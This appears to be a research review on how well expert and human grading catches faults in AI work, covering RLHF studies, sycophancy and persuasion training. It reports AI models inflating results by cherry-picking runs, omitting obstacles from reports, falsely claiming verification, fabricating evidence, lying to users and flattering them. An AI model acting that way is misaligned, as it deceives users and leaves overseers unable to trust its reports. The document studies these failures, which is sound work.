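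The human verdicts could also be too generous. The update treats them as ground truth, so its figures can't measure how many faults the evaluators missed.

GDPval and the RLI both test whether AI work is at least as good as a professional's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval but had an automation rate of only 2.5% on the RLI. However, the projects are very different, with far more 3D design, video and audio in the RLI. The gap may only mean that GPT-5.2 was worse at these, so it isn't evidence that GDPval's graders missed errors.

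### When the report leaves out the problem

A grader could open the model file to check the bathroom. Research reports are harder to check because the evidence of a fault may be in logs or failed runs that the reader never receives.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested AI models on its own work in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee and had one attempt per task, without human help. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if an employee had submitted it.

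Some of the faults were easy to see. Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded with information that it communicated little, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a more dangerous error in one of its pilot experiments, which tested other AI models. It set their token budget, a cap on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

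Suppose 70 of 100 runs gave a correct answer, eight gave a wrong one and 22 hit the cap. (Only the 22 comes from the real experiment.) The write-up would put the models' accuracy at 70%, but accuracy among the runs that finished would be 70 out of 78, or 90%. That figure could be wrong too, since the runs that hit the cap may have been on harder questions that needed longer answers. The only way to find out would be to raise the cap and run the experiment again. An experienced researcher might be suspicious of so many empty answers, but couldn't tell from the write-up alone what had caused them.

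Epoch's researchers did catch this fault, so the case also shows that careful experts can find such errors. But they had chosen the tasks themselves and, unlike many reviewers of AI work, knew what good work on them looked like.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in November with six newer models, none of which met the standard for employees. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a reason to doubt a model's assurance that its work is ready.

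A larger research project produced more misleading reports. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved at most 15% of that method's gains, after an adjustment for how much Sol's technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique achieved no gains, though Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up.

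Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. Training involves chance, so even a useless technique will sometimes score well. Suppose the standard method and a useless new one both average 50 points, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs with the new method will average about 51.5. If the report mentions only that best score, the reader sees a gain of about 1.5 points where there was none.

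The models' working records show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier methods the models had built on. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the techniques were unhelpful, already known, or both.

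A specialist could check the reasoning and mathematics in one of these write-ups and find little wrong, and might recognise an old idea behind the new name. But nobody can tell from a single reported score how many runs came before it, and Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves.

OpenAI found a related problem in its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety summary, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra was. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Although their reporting got worse in these tests, the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace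 tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made the omissions much less common.

For a reviewer who sees only the final report, omissions like this make a clean report weaker evidence that the task went smoothly. Suppose an AI system meets a serious obstacle in 200 of 1,000 tasks. If it mentions 90% of them, 820 reports will contain no warning, and 20 of those (2.4%) will have left out an obstacle. If it mentions only half, 900 reports will contain no warning, and 100 (11%) will have left one out. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, and the clean reports may look the same.

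In the bakery's case, the system might have been unable to open the amendment and written the memo from the main lease alone. If the memo mentions this, any lawyer will know within seconds not to send it. If it doesn't, the lawyer has to discover that a second document exists, open it and compare the notice periods. Knowing property law helps with the last step but not with noticing that the system skipped a file.

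Sometimes the report also contains a false assurance. GPT-5.6 Sol once updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was untrue. When someone challenged it, it found that its script had assigned the expected answer instead of calculating it. A reader who trusted the word "verified" would have skipped the check that could have exposed this.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

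A research proposal may have no files or hidden logs to check. Experts can read everything that exists and still have to guess whether the idea will work.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had specialists in language processing judge ideas without knowing whether an AI system or another specialist had written them. The judges rated the AI ideas more novel. Later work, such as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), describes AI-generated ideas as often less feasible or less well grounded than human ones.

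For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both groups. They assigned the ideas at random, so the better researchers couldn't all choose the human ones. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Specialists then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

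*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas' scores on a ten-point scale fell much further than those of the human ideas.

| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 | −1.04 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 | −1.84 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 | −1.83 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 | −1.35 |

Part of the fall has nothing to do with AI, since the overall score of the human ideas also dropped, by 0.63 points. Reviewers may be stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. If this strictness affected both groups equally, the first judges overrated the AI ideas by the remaining 1.35 points relative to the human ones.

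Effectiveness is the most informative of the four scores because reviewers of the proposals had to predict it, while reviewers of the papers had experimental results. Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their apparent lead, but it is weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

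On average, the judges predicted the effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly and overestimated that of the AI ideas by nearly two points. Nobody had yet tried any of the ideas, which may have made it impossible to tell which would work, but that alone should have led to similar errors for both groups, so something about the AI proposals made them seem more promising than they were.

The way the AI system chose its ideas may be part of the reason. It generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records over several rounds. Picking the most promising-looking ideas out of thousands favours those that look better than they are, even if the ranking is fairly good. The human specialists' ideas didn't go through a contest of that size.

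The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they could see the method in detail. Or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else, which would have biased the later novelty scores. Carrying out an idea gives firm evidence of whether it works, but reviewers still have to judge its other qualities, such as novelty.

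All of these ideas came from a 2024 system, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current models. Judges still face the same difficulty, because a proposal contains no results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists two open directions from the study: training models to predict how an experiment will turn out, and feeding real outcomes back into the choice of ideas.

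### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a stricter check than almost any other profession. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language that a computer can verify, so checking the proof no longer depends on a referee's patience or the author's tone. Formal proofs also let mathematicians recheck human work that experts approved long ago.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's account, dozens of AI agents directed by its staff completed the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

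Referees and later readers missed these errors in work where nobody had used an image generator or hidden a failed run, so missed errors are probably not peculiar to AI work. Even a conscientious referee can't check every step of a proof that long with equal care, and a specialist who knows that a result is true may pass over a small gap in its proof. Inattention and trust probably both played a part, but we can't tell from the errors how much each contributed.

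The project doesn't give a detection rate for referees either. Authors corrected the errors that referees caught before publication, so only the missed ones were left to find. If a hundred errors remained, referees could have caught 20 out of 120 or 9,900 out of 10,000.

The minor errors are also why counting errors isn't enough to judge a reviewer. A referee who overlooked many small gaps could still judge correctly that the overall argument was sound. The bakery's lawyer could correct every clumsy sentence in a memo and still reach the wrong verdict by missing a single number.

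When a computer checks a formal proof, it confirms that the argument establishes the statement exactly as written. A mathematician still has to judge whether that statement, with all its definitions, means what people think it means.

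## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Training on lawyers' approval could make the errors that lawyers miss more common. Wen and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how often people approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF. This is the most direct experiment on the question, but the judges were not senior professionals, and other researchers later found serious faults in the training method.

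### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, a language model received a question about a long passage and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The wrong answer was the one earlier human readers had found most tempting. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

Wen and colleagues used two models, each with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small by commercial standards. They first trained each one to imitate example answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on about 8,500 human judgments of argued answers, and a general one, trained on about 38,700 preferences of ordinary Chatbot Arena users.

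The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

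The judges of the reading task were 35 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten college students in computing or electronics, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. The researchers had hired 65 people and dropped 20 after a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. The remaining 45 were competent, but few if any were experts in the way a lawyer is an expert on leases.

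The judges had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether the outputs came from a model before or after RLHF. An output counted as approved if the judge was more than 50% confident it was correct, so a judge who was unsure withheld approval.

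| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

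Greater generosity can't explain the reading results. About half of the reading answers were correct, so if judges had approved right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, their error rate would have stayed about the same. If exactly half were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and error imply that, with the task-specific reward, approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points while approval of correct answers fell by about 10. With the general reward, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 for correct ones. (The false approval rates in the table differ slightly from this because Wen and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model got wrong both times.)

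The judges tried as hard after RLHF as before. Reading judges used their full three minutes in both cases, and programming judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Most judges also made more errors after RLHF (between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up), so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing?

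In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more plausible. On a question about open-access journals, it defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF, whereas before it had sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

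Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. On one problem, the judge rejected the earlier program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, and approved the later one, which passed only 26.8%. The later programs also had more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, so judges found them hard to read and had to rely on testing. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, because training rewarded programs for passing easy tests and the judges also wrote easy tests.

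To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the smaller rise was partly because training did not reward better explanations. Judges found the explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure, which counted as withholding approval. The programming result is clearer evidence, because judges became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

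Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on programs from their RLHF model. It detected bad programs little better than chance, although an almost identical method can detect them with near-perfect accuracy when the model has been deliberately sabotaged. A method that detects planted deception may therefore miss errors that training has unintentionally made convincing.

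### A model that couldn't see the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the original experiment's code made the training unrealistic and encouraged the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect. They had planned to build on the work and noticed the problems while reproducing it.

The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the code cut each one to 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored each answer and argument without access to any of the passage. In the bakery's case, this would be like giving an AI system only the first page of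 the lease, asking it for a memo, and then having someone who had never seen the lease grade the result.

Under these conditions the reward could hardly favour correct answers, and the model usually couldn't work them out, so arguing more plausibly was nearly the only way to raise the score. The starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues hadn't known. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. If the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always picks one letter will be right half the time, however well it argues.

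GPT-4o applied a strict test, since it was prompted to judge whether the shortened passage settled the answer unambiguously. A passage that fails it can still make one answer more likely than the other. Correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly, presumably with the same shortened passages, so the model being trained could probably have learned to answer more accurately. But the flawed rewards did little to encourage this.

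Chandna and colleagues then corrected and reran one of the three set-ups, reading with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer language model that could read longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. As the reward increased, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

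This is strong evidence that the original reading result doesn't describe RLHF in general. When the reward model could see the passage, the model earned a higher reward by being right more often. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

The rerun also leaves the cause uncertain. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but a further run contradicts this. They removed the text again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not reappear. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have played a part. Their definition is also too narrow to settle whether people would be misled, because judges may approve more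 wrong answers if arguments become more persuasive while accuracy stays flat.

Chandna and colleagues did not test the task-specific reward model, though it should have the same problem, because its training data also lacked the passages. They also did not rerun the programming task. The code for that task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

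### The reply, and what survives

Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies may lack the computing power for long ones. They also say they hid the passage from the reward model deliberately, because real people with limited time can't check a long document against every answer, and that earlier studies of human oversight also gave judges less information than the model had.

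The second argument has some force. The lawyer who never opens the amendment is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the passage. But Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier work had help, such as a tool that verified quotations, so a model couldn't simply invent them. Wen and colleagues' own judges also had the passage on screen, and having it for three minutes is better than not having it.

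The reply's case for showing the model itself only a tenth of the passage is much weaker. Limited supervision is a realistic problem, but a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide most of the evidence from the model. The original paper didn't mention either limitation and described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. In the reply, Wen and colleagues instead call the work a "model organism", a deliberately simplified system for studying a problem, and add that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded them for doing so.

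The human measurements are still valid. After the models were trained on a reward that didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, more people believed their wrong answers, even though those people had the passage and were paid to be accurate. The programming result is more reliable than the reading results, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than human approval. The experiment therefore shows that training on a poor check can make errors harder for people to spot, but not that ordinary RLHF usually does so. The size of the effect in the reading task is a poor guide to its size in other settings.

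*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further evidence. It reports that in one test, RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to over 80%. All four kinds of misleading language it tracked, such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims, also became more common. These figures can't be compared with false approval rates, because a satisfaction rating doesn't show whether the evaluator judged the answer correct.

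### When better training raises the false approval rate

Even successful training can make a grader look worse. Suppose an AI system writes 100 memos, of which 60 are correct, 30 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a hidden one. Lawyers approve 95% of the correct memos, 10% of those with an obvious error and 70% of those with a hidden error. Training then changes how common each kind of memo is, in proportion to its approval rate.

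| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memos | 60 | 85.1 |
| Memos with an obvious error | 30 | 4.5 |
| Memos with a hidden error | 10 | 10.4 |
| False approval rate | 25% | 52% |
| Share of approved memos that are wrong | 15% | 9% |

The lawyers grade as they did before, and a client is less likely to receive a wrong memo. Yet the false approval rate has doubled because most of the remaining errors are the kind that lawyers miss, not because the model has learned a new way to mislead them.

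This harmless version doesn't fit Wen and colleagues' results, because correctness barely improved. It could fit the corrected rerun, in which correctness improved a lot. A company that trained a model on expert verdicts might see the same pattern and would need to know both rates to interpret it.

### How a preference for agreement grows

A model can win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when training will increase it.

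Suppose the bakery's owner writes, "We have to give three months' notice, don't we?" Some of the model's possible replies agree, and others correct the mistake. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model means a larger β. It follows that

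odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting replies).

Suppose the model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.25, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting reply. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time with β at 1 and 65% of the time with β at 2. If agreeing replies instead earn one point less, the share falls to 8% with β at 1. A model that never agreed with the mistake before training would not start to, because this kind of training can only change how common existing replies are.

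The difference in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that for gentle training, the average log-odds with which people prefer the agreeing reply matters, not simply how often they prefer it, so one comparison in which people almost unanimously reject the agreeing reply can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer it.

That protection can disappear when training is stronger. In an invented example, lawyers compare one correct reply with each of ten equally common replies that agree with the owner. For nine of the ten, 60% of the lawyers prefer the agreeing reply, perhaps because it sounds more helpful. The tenth contains an obvious blunder, and only 1% prefer it. On average, the agreeing replies score about 0.1 points lower than the correct one, so very gentle training makes agreement slightly less common. But with β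 at 1, agreement rises from 20% to 25%, because training almost eliminates the blunder and favours the other nine replies. Experts who reliably reject obvious errors could therefore still produce this result if they slightly preferred the subtle ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

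So the reward favoured the truth on most of these questions. But an average over all questions can hide the large minority where it didn't, and a model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before. The mathematics assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of change better than its size. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but they haven't tested this penalty, which would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

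The theory doesn't explain why people prefer agreement. They may find it polite or supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also grades the answer, because a user who believes something false will tend to reward a reply that repeats it. An independent grader may know that the belief is false. A lawyer who has read the amendment has no reason to share the bakery owner's belief, though using an independent grader helps less if lawyers often make the same mistake.

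### What happens when persuasion is the goal?

In RLHF, correct answers often win approval. Some experiments remove that connection and reward a model only for changing someone's mind. They are useful as an extreme case, but they exaggerate how much an expert's grading would push a model to mislead.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with AI models that were trying to change their opinions. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to fit a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift a person's view. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for open-source models, but only 0.6 points for models that commercial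 developers had already trained extensively.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and prompting a model to supply information persuaded people more than prompting it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Under the information prompt, one model averaged more than 25 claims per conversation, which a participant could hardly check in about nine minutes. But the participants were crowd workers giving their opinions, and nobody had asked them to judge whether the claims were true.

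*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on a language model, using a game based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. One model acted as a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as a juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that belief after three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

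When the juror started out sceptical, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Fabrication also increased with a neutral juror, but by less. Wei and colleagues used the same Qwen model to play the juror and to count the fabrications. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding persuasion can encourage fabrication, but it can't show how many of the inventions would have persuaded a person, let alone a barrister with the case file.

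Unlike Wen and colleagues' wrong answers, the inventions did not become subtler. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models the evidence list and asked whether an invented claim was true. The models recognised inventions from later in training as false more easily than earlier ones, so an expert who checked claims against the file might have caught more of them. But as training went on, the models became worse at recognising any given invention. Some of the false evidence was therefore probably a mistake and not a deliberate lie, which makes a model's assurance that it has checked its facts less useful to a grader.

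In the game, logical argument was also among the strategies associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish this honest method from fabrication. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for dishonest strategies, the models used fewer than half as many of them, but their persuasiveness also improved much less. Expert grading resembles this penalty to the extent that experts notice false claims and mark them down.

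### Users, paid annotators and experts

People who rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions differ in several ways from people a company pays to grade answers, and these differences affect what training can exploit. Arguments about RLHF often treat all human feedback as the same.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, because training on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. In one task, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The users couldn't see the failed attempt, and they tended to give bad ratings when they learned of it. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had succeeded.

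In another task, simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. After training, the chatbot identified these users from hints in the conversation and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. A check on average behaviour would have missed this almost entirely, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it.

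Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. Williams and colleagues explain that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will grade its answer, so training can only favour tactics that work on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators hold the conversation themselves and reveal something about their views. Annotators also have less reason to reward flattery, since someone else asked the question. But they often know little about the subject and have little time to check the answer.

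Carroll worked on both the user-feedback experiment and the critique of Wen and colleagues, and the two are consistent. According to the critique, optimising for user feedback has created incentives for models in real products to mislead people (OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, for example), but Wen and colleagues have not shown how strong those incentives are when paid annotators give the feedback.

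Experts are usually paid annotators too, but their knowledge should protect them from many of the tactics that worked in these experiments. An economist who studies open-access journals is less likely to be impressed by an invented statistic about them. Training can still teach a model to exploit a habit that most of the profession shares, such as trusting a memo that cites clause numbers.

MedArena's clinicians were both experts and users, since they judged answers to their own questions. They knew more than ordinary users, but if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, they would still be more likely than an independent physician to reward an answer that confirmed their first guess.

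No published study seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment with physicians, lawyers or other senior professionals. The closest evidence shows what experts prefer, not whether training misleads them. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), physicians compared a medical AI agent before and after reinforcement learning in simulated consultations, without knowing which version was which. Across 97 cases, they preferred the trained version, most clearly for how completely it gathered information from the patient (90.7% of ratings). An automated grader also scored it higher on eight of ten measures.

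The trained agent may well be better, since asking a patient more questions is often good medicine. But physicians would also prefer the trained agent if training had improved only the parts of a consultation they notice. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know which of the agent's conclusions were wrong and how often physicians accepted the wrong ones before and after training.

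## When does an expert check stop measuring quality?

Lawyers who check a lease carefully also tend to write well-organised memos, so a well-organised memo is some evidence of a careful check. That evidence weakens when developers train an AI system to win lawyers' approval, because the system can learn to organise a memo well without checking the lease.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of a public ranking of AI models, gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

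An expert check may stop measuring quality when models are trained to pass it, but it doesn't always. Training on lawyers' approval could improve legal memos a great deal, improve only their presentation, or make them worse, and approval would rise in all three cases. A check can also fail when nobody has trained models to pass it, as when the Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted too much work from newer models.

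### How verdicts become targets

Expert verdicts can influence an AI system in at least five ways.

| Route | What the verdicts change | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fit a reward model to experts' preferences | The model, through training | Direct |
| Developers use an expert-written rubric as the reward | The model, through training | Direct |
| Developers fit an AI grader to experts' scores | The model, if the grader supplies the reward, or otherwise the developers' decisions | Direct or indirect |
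| Developers write prompts that address graders' complaints | The model's instructions | Indirect |
| Developers release the version with the highest win rate | Which version users get | Indirect |

Pressure is direct when training adjusts the model after each batch of scores, and indirect when people read the verdicts and make changes themselves. GDPval's researchers applied indirect pressure when they responded to verdicts by writing a prompt to fix GPT-5's formatting.

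Direct pressure requires far more verdicts than experts can give. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an experiment on medical advice, each training run had 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, for a total of 153,600 answers to score. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) allotted 225 hours of experts' time to 300 comparisons of research plans. Direct pressure therefore usually comes from an imitation of the experts, and the model being trained can exploit the imitation's faults as well as the experts' own.

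Those faults are hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. The oldest model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove that preference, but these models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five were general-purpose reward models, so their biases may differ from those of a model fitted to professionals' verdicts.

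### Keeping the best of 16

A simple model shows how selection can raise a score without raising quality by the same amount. Suppose a developer has 16 versions of a memo-writing system, and lawyers give each one a score:

score = quality + appeal.

Appeal is everything that pleases the lawyers without improving the memos. Quality and appeal both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the versions. The developer keeps the version with the highest score. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

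If σq and σa are the standard deviations of quality and appeal, and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the score is

σs = √(σq² + σa² + 2ρσqσa),

and the expected gain in quality from keeping the best version is

1.77 × (σq² + ρσqσa) / σs.

The table gives the results with the standard deviation of appeal fixed at 1.

| Standard deviation of quality | Correlation with appeal | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal | Gain in score |
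|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.11 | 1.53 | 1.42 |

In the first row, the versions differ as much in quality as in appeal, as they might if only some of them reflected the lease's amendments. Half of the gain in score is then a gain in quality.

The second row is closer to a choice among good systems. If every version reads the amendments, the versions differ little in quality, and most of the gain in score comes from appeal. Quality still rises, because appeal that is independent of quality makes the improvement in quality smaller but doesn't reverse it. The result is similar when the versions differ in quality but lawyers can't see the difference, because errors nobody notices don't affect the score.

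Quality falls only when it conflicts strongly enough with appeal. The two conflict if, for example, an honest warning that the amendment is unsigned makes a memo less appealing, or if the system works on the layout when it could have been checking the file. The formula gives a negative gain when the correlation ρ is below −σq/σa, which is −0.5 when quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal standard deviations, quality can't fall. No study seems to have measured this correlation for professional graders, so the −0.6 in the table is only an illustration.

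The number 16 represents how strongly the developer selects. Trying more versions has diminishing returns, because the best of 1,000 is only 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. In the last row, selecting from 1,000 versions instead of 16 would increase the loss of quality from 0.11 to 0.20.

The normal distribution also makes average quality change at a constant rate as the score rises, so the model can't show quality improving and then declining. That can happen in real training if the easy improvements in quality run out, or if training produces new kinds of appeal that no early version had. The model therefore describes choosing among finished versions better than it describes a long training run.

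### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

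Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were less satisfied. These testers were experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new model, not professionals from fields such as medicine or law. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test and user results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

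The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had also been part of the reward in training. An update that had learned to win approval would probably do well on that measure. The testers' impressions don't appear to have been part of the reward, so they were closer to an independent check.

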